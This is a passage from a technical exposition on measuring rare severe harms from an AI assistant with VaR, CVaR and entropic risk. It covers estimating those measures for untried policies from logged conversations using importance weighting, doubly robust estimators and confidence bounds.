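VaR has the first three properties but is not subadditive. Föllmer and Weber prove this with two events whose probabilities are each below the threshold but add up to more than it. Suppose that an assistant causes medical harm of severity 50 in 0.8% of conversations and privacy harm of severity 50 in a different 0.8%. If a separate team measures each kind of harm at $q$ = 1%, both teams find a VaR of 0. But the assistant causes harm in 1.6% of conversations, so the VaR of the total is 50. Both teams could therefore approve an assistant that fails the same test when the harms are combined. CVaR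 is 40 for each kind of harm and 50 for the total, which is below the sum of 80.

The problem disappears if the harms jointly follow a normal distribution and $q$ is at most one half. But severity is zero in nearly every conversation, so its distribution is far from normal. A developer who wants a measure that never falls below VaR can use CVaR, which is the smallest such measure among convex measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes.

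CVaR measures only the tail, so two assistants could have the same CVaR even if one annoys most of its users and the other helps them. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) addresses this with spectral risk measures, which average all outcomes but give the worst ones more weight. The simplest example is a weighted average of the mean and CVaR.

### Why entropic risk is convex but not coherent

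*Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) recounts that some researchers have always doubted positive homogeneity. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, pointed out that risk can grow faster than the size of a position, for example because a very large holding is hard to sell. A similar argument could apply to an assistant whose advice reaches many people. If the advice makes a thousand of them ill at once, hospitals may be unable to treat them all, so the harm could be more than a thousand times that of one illness.

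Föllmer and Schied kept monotonicity and translation invariance, but replaced the other two axioms with a weaker one, convexity:

$$\rho(\theta S + (1-\theta)S') \le \theta\,\rho(S) + (1-\theta)\,\rho(S'), \qquad 0 \le \theta \le 1.$$

If the developer scores each conversation by a weighted average of medical and privacy harm, the risk of the combined score can't exceed the same weighted average of the two separate risks.

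They also proved that, with finitely many possible outcomes, every convex risk measure has the form

$$\rho(S) = \max_v \left\{ \mathbb{E}[\,vS\,] - \alpha(v) \right\},$$

where $v$ again changes the mix of conversations and $\alpha(v)$ is a penalty for doing so. For CVaR, the penalty is zero if no weight exceeds $1/q$ and infinite otherwise. For entropic risk, it is $\mathbb{E}[v \log v]/\lambda$, the relative entropy between the new mix and the old one, divided by $\lambda$. The opponent can therefore make any conversation as common as it likes, but pays more for larger changes.

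Under policy Q with $\lambda = 0.1$, the opponent does best by raising the share of severe failures from 0.1% to about 96%. This brings average severity to about 96, and subtracting a penalty of about 64 gives the entropic risk of 31.

A convex measure is coherent only if its penalty is always either zero or infinite. The entropic penalty also takes values in between, so entropic risk is not coherent. For example, suppose that two kinds of harm each have severity 10 and always occur together, in 1% of conversations. With $\lambda = 0.1$, each has an entropic risk of 0.17, but their total has a risk of 0.62, which is more than the sum of 0.34. If the two kinds of harm occurred independently, the risk of their total would equal the sum of their risks.

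Because the measure is not positively homogeneous, the choice of $\lambda$ depends on the severity scale. If the developer switches from a 0–100 scale to a 0–1 scale, $\lambda$ must rise from 0.1 to 10 to keep the same ranking. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.1, the risk of policy Q is only about 5% higher than that of policy P, instead of more than 180 times as high.

### Why yes/no labels are not enough

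Many graders record only whether a conversation contains a severe failure. Suppose that each failure has severity $D$, everything else has severity 0, and the failure rate is $p$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q = \begin{cases} D\,p/q & \text{if } p \le q \\ D & \text{if } p > q \end{cases} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Ent}_\lambda = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\left(1 + p\,(e^{\lambda D} - 1)\right).$$

If all failures have severity 1, CVaR is the failure rate divided by $q$, as long as the rate is below $q$. Entropic risk also rises with the failure rate and depends on nothing else about the policy. Both measures therefore rank policies in the same order as the failure rate, except that CVaR gives the same score to all policies with rates above $q$.

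In the earlier example with three modes, direct answers failed severely in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and cautious ones in 1 of every 40,000. With $D = 100$ and $q$ = 0.1%, their CVaRs are 10 and 2.5, still a fourfold difference. With $\lambda = 0.1$, their entropic risks are 11.6 and 4.4.

Changing $q$ or $\lambda$ doesn't help, and neither does switching to another monotone measure that depends only on the distribution of severity. The policies differ only in their failure rate, so no such measure can rank a policy with a higher rate as safer.

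A tail measure therefore adds information beyond the failure rate only if severity has grades. The grades can be coarse, and three levels (0, 10 and 100) are enough to separate P from Q. But someone has to decide how much worse one failure is than another. A developer who can't do this may as well report the failure rate, which is easier to explain.

### How errors in the distribution affect each measure

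The developer can only estimate a policy's distribution of severity. Huang and colleagues introduced Lipschitz risk measures to limit how much an error in this estimate can change the result. Let $F(t)$ be the cumulative distribution, the share of conversations with severity $t$ or lower. A risk measure is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, for any two cumulative distributions $F$ and $G$,

$$|\rho(F) - \rho(G)| \le L\,\sup_t |F(t) - G(t)|.$$

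The right-hand side is $L$ times the largest gap between the two distributions. On a severity scale from 0 to $D$, the constants follow from writing each measure in terms of $1 - F(t)$, the share of conversations worse than $t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[S] &= \int_0^D (1 - F(t))\,dt \\
\mathrm{CVaR}_q(S) &= \int_0^D \min\left\{\frac{1 - F(t)}{q},\, 1\right\} dt \\
\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda S}\right] &= 1 + \int_0^D \lambda e^{\lambda t}\,(1 - F(t))\,dt
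\end{aligned}$$

Suppose that $F$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ at every severity. Severities span a range of length $D$, so the error in the mean is at most $D\varepsilon$, and its constant is $D$. CVaR divides by $q$, so its error is at most $D\varepsilon/q$, and its constant is $D/q$.

For entropic risk, the integral changes by at most $\varepsilon(e^{\lambda D} - 1)$. The average exponential is at least 1, where the slope of the logarithm is at most 1, so taking the logarithm can't enlarge the error. Dividing by $\lambda$ bounds the change in entropic risk by $\varepsilon$ times the constant $(e^{\lambda D} - 1)/\lambda$, which Wan, Li and Wu (2026) derive in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*.

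Policy Q illustrates what these constants mean. Its cumulative distribution differs by at most 0.001 from that of an assistant that never does harm.

| Measure | Constant for D = 100 | Largest change the constant allows | Actual difference between Q and the harmless assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR, q = 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR, q = 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
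| Entropic risk, λ = 0.01 | 172 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.1 | 220,000 | 220 | 31 |

For the mean and CVaR, the actual difference is as large as the constants allow. At $q$ = 0.1%, an error of one part in a thousand in the distribution can move CVaR across the entire scale. The constant for entropic risk at $\lambda = 0.1$ overstates the difference because the logarithm flattens out, but a change of 31 points is still large. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.01 makes the measure much more stable, but it then differs little from the mean.

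Wan and colleagues conclude that, as the log grows, the error from choosing a policy by a Lipschitz risk measure shrinks as quickly as the error from choosing by the mean. But the error is also multiplied by the measure's Lipschitz constant, which for CVaR at 0.1% is 1,000 times the constant for the mean.

VaR has no Lipschitz constant. If failures of severity 100 occur in exactly 0.1% of conversations, VaR at 0.1% is 0. If the rate rises to 0.1001%, VaR jumps to 100, although the distribution has changed by only one part in a million.

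Some statisticians nevertheless prefer VaR because a few extreme outcomes hardly affect it. Föllmer and Weber cite a proposal by Kou and Peng to return to VaR for this robustness. VaR may suit a bank whose data contain misleading outliers, but a developer trying to prevent rare severe failures cares about the extreme outcomes.

### What a maximum severity assumes

These constants depend on a maximum severity $D$, the highest score any outcome can get. If $D$ is 100 and the death of one user scores 100, an answer that helps someone kill a thousand people also scores 100. Every measure in this section would treat the two outcomes as equally bad.

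The developer could reserve a score of 100 for the larger catastrophe. If severity is proportional to the number of deaths, one death would then score 0.1, and most logged failures would score close to zero. Raising the maximum to 1,000 instead would preserve existing scores, but CVaR's constant would grow tenfold. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the constant for entropic risk would grow from 220,000 to about $3 \times 10^{44}$.

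If severity has no maximum, neither the mean nor CVaR has a Lipschitz constant, because a tiny share of conversations could do unlimited harm. Entropic risk can be infinite even when average severity is finite. A bounded scale is therefore practical for failures of roughly known size, such as bad medical advice to one person. The developer needs separate rules for catastrophes beyond the top of the scale, because a low CVaR doesn't show how far past the top an outcome might go.

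### The tail of all traffic and the tail within one prompt

Huang et al. and Wan et al. combine the outcomes from all contexts into one distribution and apply a risk measure to it. The tail of this distribution, called the pooled tail, contains the worst conversations from all traffic. A developer can also calculate a separate tail for each prompt, which reflects only the randomness that remains once the prompt is fixed, such as variation in the model's wording and the user's reaction.

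Pooled risk can be low even when a few people face a high risk. Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 comes from someone in crisis, and the assistant fails with severity 100 in half of those conversations and nowhere else. The pooled CVaR at 1% is 0.5, while the CVaR for crisis prompts is 100.

The pooled tail can also be worse than the tail of every prompt. Suppose that half of all conversations always have severity 10, and the other half have severity 100 with probability 0.1% and are otherwise harmless. Each half has a CVaR of 10 at $q$ = 1%. But the worst 1% of all traffic consists of the severe failures (0.05% of traffic) and conversations with severity 10 (0.95%), so the pooled CVaR is 14.5.

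This can't happen with entropic risk. The average exponential over all traffic is the average of the separate prompts' average exponentials, so if every prompt has an entropic risk of 10, the pooled risk is also 10. Föllmer and Weber connect this property to backtesting, which means checking past risk forecasts against what happened. A scoring rule can reward accurate forecasts of a measure only if the measure has this property.

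The best policy can depend on whether CVaR is calculated for each prompt or over all traffic. Suppose that direct answers about recipes have severity 2 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, while cautious answers always cause irritation of severity 1. CVaR at 1% is then 2 for direct answers and 1 for cautious ones. A developer who minimises CVaR for each prompt would choose caution, raising average severity on recipes from 0.02 to 1. If medical failures worse than severity 2 already fill the worst 1% of all traffic, this choice does not change CVaR over all traffic.

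The tail pooled across all prompts is the better target for reducing severe failures across the whole service. The developer can also calculate tails for broad categories, such as conversations with people in crisis, to protect small groups. A separate tail for each prompt would usually be impossible to estimate from logs, because most long prompts appear only once.

### Whole conversations and single turns

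A conversation with several turns also requires a choice about when to apply the risk measure. Static risk applies it once, to the total severity of the conversation. Recursive risk applies it at the last turn, adds the result to the severity of the turn before, applies the measure again and continues back to the start. If $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ are the severities of successive turns, then

$$\text{static risk} = \rho(S_1 + S_2 + S_3 + \cdots), \qquad \text{recursive risk} = \rho\big(S_1 + \rho(S_2 + \rho(S_3 + \cdots))\big),$$

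where each inner $\rho$ takes into account the conversation so far.

Suppose that 1% of conversations turn to a sensitive topic, and all others are harmless. Once the topic comes up, the assistant can answer directly, which causes harm of severity 100 in 1% of cases, or hand the user over to a person, which always causes a delay of severity 20. With $q$ = 1% and $\lambda = 0.1$, the risks are:

| Measure | Direct answer | Handover |
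|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, at the start of the conversation | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR, once the topic has come up | 100 | 20 |
| Recursive CVaR, at the start | 100 | 20 |
| Entropic risk, at the start | 11.6 | 0.6 |
| Entropic risk, once the topic has come up | 54 | 20 |

At the start, the worst 1% of conversations are the sensitive ones, and direct answers give them an average severity of only 1, so static CVaR favours direct answers. Once the sensitive topic has come up, CVaR covers only the worst 1% of the sensitive conversations, and it favours handover. This reversal is called time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best at the start may no longer be best when it is time to carry it out.

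Recursive CVaR favours handover from the start, but it takes the worst 1% twice, so it is sensitive to an outcome that occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000. With another uncertain turn, it could be just as sensitive to one that occurs in 1 in a million. A developer who sets $q$ to 1% may not intend to be this cautious.

Handover is better under entropic risk at both points. The exponential of a total is the product of the exponentials for each turn, so the static and recursive versions of entropic risk are equal if every turn counts the same. They generally differ if later turns count for less, as in many models of repeated decisions. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) study this discounted case in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* and describe the two versions as not directly comparable.

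Many learning algorithms instead choose each action by applying the same risk measure to the total outcome from that point on. Moghimi and Ku warn that the resulting policy may minimise neither static nor recursive risk. In the example, an assistant that applied CVaR only after the topic had come up would choose handover, although handover's static CVaR is 20 times as high.

Moghimi and Ku prefer static risk because its tail fraction refers to whole sequences of decisions, which makes it easier to interpret. In their experiments, their algorithms, which optimise static spectral measures, outperformed earlier risk-sensitive methods, including when learning only from existing data. Under a static measure, the right level of caution at each turn depends on what has already happened, so the assistant has to keep track of the harm so far.

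Recursive entropic risk can also require a huge amount of data. Bahrami and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of records any algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy grows exponentially with the risk parameter multiplied by the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of future turns that matter. With a risk parameter of 0.5 and at most one point at stake per turn, lengthening the horizon from 10 turns to 20 multiplies the exponential part of their bound by about 150. Their result covers problems with a finite set of situations and actions, whereas an assistant can face an almost unlimited number of conversations.

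## Estimating a new policy's tail from old logs

A developer who has chosen a risk measure still has to estimate it for a candidate policy that has never run. Importance weights can estimate the share of conversations at or below any severity, so Huang and colleagues first estimate the candidate's whole cumulative distribution and then calculate the risk measure from it:

1. Give each record its importance weight.
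2. For each severity $t$, add up the weights of the records with severity $t$ or lower and divide by the number of records, $n$.
3. Repair the result if it isn't a valid cumulative distribution. Clip any value above 1 to 1. If the values fall anywhere as severity rises, replace each one with the highest so far.
4. Calculate CVaR, entropic risk or any other measure from the repaired distribution.

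In symbols, the second step is

$$\hat F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i \le t\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

### A worked example with ten records

Suppose the logging policy answered directly with probability 0.8 and cautiously with probability 0.2, and the candidate would use probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Each direct record then gets a weight of 0.5 and each cautious record a weight of 3. The table sorts ten records by severity. Its last two columns show running totals of the weights, one starting from each end of the table, divided by ten.

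| Severity | Mode | Weight | Total from the mildest record | Total from the worst record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Direct | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 0 | Direct | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| 0 | Cautious | 3 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 0 | Direct | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 5 | Cautious | 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 10 | Direct | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20 | Cautious | 3 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| 40 | Direct | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 60 | Direct | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
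| 100 | Direct | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.05 |

By chance, the log contains three cautious records instead of the expected two, so the weights add up to 12.5 rather than 10. The estimated cumulative probability, summed from the mildest record upwards, passes 1 at severity 20. Clipping caps it at 1, so the three worst records, with severities of 40, 60 and 100, don't affect the estimate, and CVaR at $q$ = 10% comes out as 20.

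With only one cautious record, the opposite would happen. The weights would add up to 7.5, and the calculation would assign the maximum severity to the missing quarter of conversations.

Huang and colleagues wrote their procedure for rewards, where high values are good, so clipping removes the best outcomes. On a severity scale it removes the worst ones. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, describe an alternative, which is to estimate the share of conversations above each severity:

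$$\hat p(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i > t\}.$$

This amounts to counting from the worst record, so any error in the total weight ends up among the harmless conversations. In the example, the worst 10% is 5% with severity 100 and 5% with severity 60, so CVaR is 80.

A third option, called self-normalisation, is to divide by the sum of the weights, 12.5, instead of by the number of records.

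| Method | Average severity | VaR, q = 10% | CVaR, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the mildest record and clip | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Count from the worst record | 18 | 40 | 80 |
| Self-normalise | 14.4 | 40 | 72 |

The direction of counting still matters in a large log. In the earlier example with one million conversations, the number of cautious records would typically vary by about 270 from one log to another, which changes the total weight for "always cautious" by about 0.34%. If a developer counts from the mildest record, an excess of that size removes the worst 0.34% of conversations, including every severe failure, while an equal shortfall adds 34 points to CVaR at $q$ = 1%. The true CVaR is 0.25 if severe failures of severity 100 are the only harm.

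### Plain, self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

The doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model that predicts severity. Let $m(t; x, a)$ be the model's predicted chance that action $a$ in context $x$ leads to a severity above $t$. The estimate is

$$\hat p_{\mathrm{DR}}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,m(t; x_i, a) + w_i\big(\mathbf{1}\{s_i > t\} - m(t; x_i, a_i)\big)\right].$$

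The inner sum is the model's prediction for the candidate. The remaining term corrects it by the weighted difference between what happened and what the model predicted.

Suppose the model predicts a severity above 20 for 30% of direct answers and 10% of cautious ones. Its prediction for the candidate is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%. In the ten records, three of the seven direct answers and none of the three cautious answers exceeded 20. The correction is therefore (0.5 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.3)/10, or −4.5 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 18% to 13.5%. The plain estimate, counted from the worst record, is 15%, and the self-normalised one is 12%.

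The correction can push an estimate below 0 or above 1, or make the distribution fall where it should rise, so the procedure needs the "highest so far" repair.

Writing $p$ for the candidate's true share of conversations above $t$, the estimators compare as follows:

| Estimator | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None, given overlap and correct propensities | $\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2\,\mathbf{1}\{S>t\}] - p^2\big)/n$ |
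| Self-normalised | Some in small logs, vanishing as the log grows | About $\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2(\mathbf{1}\{S>t\} - p)^2\big]/n$ |
| Doubly robust | None under the same conditions as the plain estimator, even if the model is wrong | Often lower than plain if the model is good, but higher if it is bad |
| Model alone | The model's own average error, which more weighting cannot reveal | Usually low |

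When the developer has to estimate the propensities, the doubly robust estimator still approaches the right answer as the log grows if either the model or the estimated propensities approach the truth, which is why it is called doubly robust.

The CVaR estimate can be biased even when the estimated distribution is unbiased. In the minimisation formula for CVaR, the weighted average is unbiased for any fixed threshold $z$. But the developer picks the threshold that gives the lowest value in the sample, so the estimate is slightly too low on average.

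These refinements barely matter for rare failures once the developer counts from the worst record. For "always cautious", self-normalisation removes the 0.34% variation in total weight, but the policy's estimated failure rate still has a relative standard error of 71% because the log contains only about two failures.

The doubly robust estimator is little better. Huang and colleagues split the variance into three parts, which come from random outcomes, the mix of contexts and the logging policy's choice of actions. A good model reduces only the third part. If every cautious answer has the same 1 in 40,000 chance of a severe failure, that part is less than 1/40,000 of the total variance. A model can help more when failures are concentrated in contexts it can identify in advance.

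Their experiments show larger gains because they estimated CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, which are far more common than the worst 0.1%. They turned two classification datasets into logs, using a logging policy that followed the target policy 10% of the time and otherwise acted at random. On page-layout data, where the model fitted well, the doubly robust estimator needed about a tenth as much data as weighting alone to reach the same error. On handwritten digits, it did worse than weighting alone with small samples and better with large ones.

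### What the general guarantee says about CVaR

Huang and colleagues also prove how far the estimated distribution can be from the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error at every severity is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{4\,w_{\max}\log(4/\delta)}{n} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]\log(4/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. Huang and colleagues note that the bound holds with or without clipping. Multiplying $\varepsilon$ by a measure's Lipschitz constant, which is $D/q$ for CVaR on a severity scale from 0 to $D$, bounds the error in that measure. All such bounds hold at once, so a developer can report the mean, CVaR and entropic risk together without weakening the guarantee.

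The easiest test is a log in which every weight is 1, because the candidate is the logging policy itself. For this case, statisticians have a sharper classical result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 95% confidence and one million records, it gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2 \times 1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0014.$$

The estimated distribution is very accurate, but $D/q$ is 10,000 at $q$ = 1%, so the upper bound on the CVaR error is about 14 points. At $q$ = 0.1% the bound is 136 points on a 100-point scale, so it gives no information about the error.

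The weighted bound is even weaker. For "always cautious", the largest weight and the average squared weight are both 12.5, and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.021. The bound on the error at $q$ = 1% is then 212 points.

Wan and colleagues replace the largest weight with an average calculated from the log. This helps when a few contexts have tiny propensities, but it doesn't help here because the propensity is the same everywhere. Their bound also covers logs without full overlap by adding the share of contexts where the logging policy could not have taken the candidate's action. If that share is 1%, the bound grows by 0.01, which is enough to move CVaR at $q$ = 1% across the whole scale.

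The developer must also decide how to count those contexts. Wan and colleagues allow any assumption about the outcomes in them, and the cautious one is that every outcome has the maximum severity.

### Why CVaR is more accurate than this guarantee

The general bound is loose because it allows the same error at every severity. Random error is largest in the middle of a distribution and much smaller in the tail. With one million unweighted records, the estimated share above the median has a standard error of 0.0005, while an estimated share of 1% has a standard error of 0.0001. Dividing the smaller error by $q$ and multiplying by $D$ gives 1 point of CVaR instead of 14.

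The general formula follows from fixing the threshold $z$ at VaR. The CVaR estimate is then $z$ plus the average of $w\max(S-z,0)/q$, so its variance is at most

$$\frac{1}{n q^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[w^2 \max(S-z,0)^2\right] = \frac{1}{n q^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[w \max(S-z,0)^2\right].$$

The excess over the threshold is at most $D$, and it is above zero in at most a fraction $q$ of the candidate's conversations. If all weights are 1, the variance is therefore at most $D^2/(qn)$, and the standard error is at most

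$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{qn}}.$$

The general bound gives an error of order $D/(q\sqrt{n})$, which is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{q}$. That factor is 10 at $q$ = 1% and about 32 at $q$ = 0.1%.

For "always cautious", every record that counts has a weight of 12.5, so $n$ becomes 1,000,000/12.5 = 80,000, the number of cautious records. At $q$ = 1%, the standard error is at most 100/√800, or about 3.5 points.

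A standard error is not a guarantee, but *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) gives one with the same dependence on $q$ for unweighted data with bounded outcomes. The guarantee also applies to "always cautious" because the system picked modes with the same probabilities in every context, so the cautious records are an ordinary random sample of what the candidate would do.

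| Error in CVaR, in points out of 100 | q = 1% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One million unweighted records: general 95% guarantee | 14 | 136 |
| One million unweighted records: 95% guarantee specific to CVaR | 3.5 | 11 |
| One million unweighted records: standard error, at most | 1 | 3.2 |
| "Always cautious": general 95% guarantee | 212 | 2,115 |
| "Always cautious": 95% guarantee specific to CVaR | 12 | 41 |
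| "Always cautious": standard error, at most | 3.5 | 11 |

These limits allow for the worst possible tail. If the only harm is a severe failure in 1 in 40,000 conversations, the true CVaR at $q$ = 1% is 0.25 points, and the standard error of the estimate is about 0.18 points. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) derives an error limit that shrinks with the true CVaR. In this case, it implies that the estimate is unlikely to be more than 1.4 points too low. But a developer cannot calculate this limit directly from the log, because it depends on the unknown true CVaR.

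### A confidence band with different widths

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues independently developed the same weighted distribution in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021). They bounded it differently, by choosing a few severities and calculating a separate confidence interval for the distribution at each. Because a cumulative distribution never decreases, these intervals also limit its values between those severities. The resulting band can be narrower in the tail than in the middle.

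The highest CVaR that fits inside the band is an upper limit on the candidate's CVaR. Suppose the intervals allow at most 0.05% of conversations to be worse than severity 50 and at most 0.08% to be worse than severity 10. At $q$ = 0.1%, the worst case puts 0.05% of conversations at severity 100, 0.03% at 50 and 0.02% at 10, which gives a CVaR of 67. The developer could lower this limit by adding intervals at more severities, but each interval would have to be wider to keep the same overall confidence.

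Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a robot-like agent moving around a grid. Narrowing the limits on CVaR and variance took more data than narrowing those on the median. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the records and recalculates the estimate, gave much narrower limits, but they are not guaranteed to contain the true value as often as stated.

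The band can also allow for changes in traffic. If the future distribution differs from the past one by at most a given amount at every severity, the developer can widen the band by that amount. In a simulated recommender whose users' interests changed over time, bands that ignored the change did not contain the true future distribution.

### Weights on the worst records

Developers often summarise the quality of a weighted log by its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information, commonly calculated as $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. Effective sample size can be misleading for tail risk, because the variance of CVaR depends only on the weights of conversations beyond the threshold. *Computation of VaR and CVaR using stochastic approximations and unconstrained importance sampling* applies the same fact in simulations, where the analyst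 can choose a sampling distribution that produces more extreme outcomes, but a developer with an old log can't change how it was sampled.

Suppose 1% of one million conversations are medical. Severe failures occur in 1 in 100 medical conversations, whatever the mode, and in no others. The logging policy handed 2% of conversations over to a person. One candidate policy hands over every medical conversation and leaves the rest unchanged, while another hands over everything except medical conversations.

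| | Hand over all medical conversations | Hand over all other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 671,000 | 20,200 |
| Medical records with a weight above zero | 200 | 10,000 |
| Weight of each of those records | 50 | 1 |
| Severe failures expected among them | 2 | 100 |
| Standard error of the failure rate | 71% | 10% |

The candidate with the much larger effective sample size has a much less reliable estimate, so a developer should calculate how many records the tail estimate depends on and check whether one or two of them contribute most of the weight.

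The earlier router example shows how a few large weights can distort an estimate. Chandak and colleagues prove that weighting corrects the confounding in such a log if the log contains the true propensities, even if it lacks the information the router used. The careful model got 90% of distressed users and 1% of everyone else, so its records have a weight of 1.11 for distressed users and 100 for everyone else. The weighted estimates average about 5 severe failures per million conversations for the careful model and 20 for the default, which restores the true fourfold difference.

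But half of the careful model's 5 failures come from users who are not distressed, and a log will contain only 0.025 such failures on average. About 40 out of 41 logs will contain none, and their estimates will typically be around 2.5 per million, half the true rate. In the remaining logs, a single failure with a weight of 100 will push the estimate above 100 per million, more than twenty times the true rate.

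Metelli, Russo and Restelli study this problem in general in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*. They prove that, for some pairs of policies, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% makes the plain estimator's error limit about seven times as large. For an estimator with well-behaved errors, the limit would be only about 1.5 times as large.

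Their remedy is to shrink large weights smoothly, replacing $w$ with

$$\frac{w}{1 - c + c\,w}, \qquad 0 \le c \le 1.$$

With $c$ = 0.01, a weight of 100 becomes about 50, while a weight of 1.11 hardly changes. Shrinking the weights makes extreme estimates less likely but introduces bias. In the router example, the average estimate for the careful model falls from about 5 failures per million to 3.7. If the candidate's failures tend to occur where the logging policy seldom took the same action, the bias makes the candidate look safer than it is.

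### When the log contains no failures

The log of one million conversations also contains 20,000 handovers to a person. Suppose none of them ended in a severe failure. The weighted estimate of the failure rate for "always hand over" is then zero, and so is its estimated standard error. The bootstrap doesn't help, because resampling records without failures can't produce one.

A developer can still calculate the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the data. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

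$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20,000 handovers, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 6,700. Direct answers fail in 1 in 10,000 conversations, so we cannot conclude from the log that handovers are safer. If handovers failed as often as direct answers, there would still be a 14% chance of finding no failures in 20,000 of them. The upper limit on CVaR at $q$ = 0.1% is 15 points, compared with an estimate of 0.

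The cautious mode has a better upper limit despite having more recorded failures. It failed twice in 80,000 answers, which gives a 95% upper limit of 1 in 12,700. That limit is just below the rate for direct answers, so the log provides some evidence that caution helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Both calculations assume that the records are a random sample of the conversations the candidate would have. If propensities vary between contexts, a simple count of records isn't enough. For example, a thousand harmless handovers of recipe questions provide little evidence about the risk of handing over someone in crisis.

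The same arithmetic shows how much data a developer would need:

| Goal | Records of that mode | Conversations in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Show that handovers fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, if none fail | 30,000 | 1.5 million |
| Show that handovers fail in fewer than 1 in 40,000 conversations, if none fail | 120,000 | 6 million |
| Estimate the rate for direct answers with a standard error of 20% | 250,000 | 280,000 |
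| Estimate the rate for cautious answers with a standard error of 20% | 1 million | 12.5 million |

The last two rows follow because a count of $k$ rare failures has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so a relative standard error of 20% requires 25 failures. Raising the propensity of the cautious mode from 0.08 to 0.5 would reduce the number of conversations needed from 12.5 million to 2 million. A developer can do this only for future logs, and only if the company considers the mode safe enough to use more often.

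### Conversations with several turns

If the assistant makes a new choice at each turn, the weight of the whole conversation is the product of the weights for its turns:

$$w = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_h \mid x_h)}{\mu(a_h \mid x_h)},$$

where $H$ is the number of turns and $x_h$ includes everything said before turn $h$. Chandak and colleagues use this product to weight the total outcome, and warn that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of turns.

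In the three-mode example, suppose the system had picked a mode afresh at every turn of a five-turn conversation. Only about three of the million conversations would be cautious throughout, each with a weight of about 305,000. If the system instead picks one mode for the whole conversation, 80,000 conversations are cautious throughout, each with a weight of 12.5. But a log collected this way can't be used to evaluate policies that switch modes partway through.

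Small changes in behaviour also compound over a conversation. If the average squared weight is 1.1 per turn and the turns are independent, it grows to 6.7 after 20 turns, so one million conversations give about as much information as 150,000 unweighted ones. After 200 turns it is 190 million, and one million conversations give less information than a single unweighted one.

The 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues extends the doubly robust estimator to such sequences. It starts with a model of how situations develop after each action. Working backwards from the last turn, the estimator takes the model's predicted distribution of total harm and corrects it using what happened next. Let $\bar F_h(t)$ be the model's prediction at turn $h$ before the assistant acts, and $\bar F_h(t; a_h)$ its prediction after action $a_h$. If $s_h$ is the harm done at that turn and $w_h$ its weight, then

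$$\hat F_h(t) = \bar F_h(t) + w_h\left[\hat F_{h+1}(t - s_h) - \bar F_h(t; a_h)\right].$$

The distribution for the next turn uses $t - s_h$ because some of the harm has already occurred. A good model makes the term in brackets small, so large weights add less variance, but it cannot remove the randomness in how users respond. For one class of problems, the paper proves that no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect model. Even this minimum variance contains the squared product of the weights from earlier turns.

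The paper also gives a lower bound on the error of any CVaR estimator, including biased ones. It states that, for a large enough log, the average error in the hardest case is at least a constant times

$$\frac{D}{q}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}{n}}.$$

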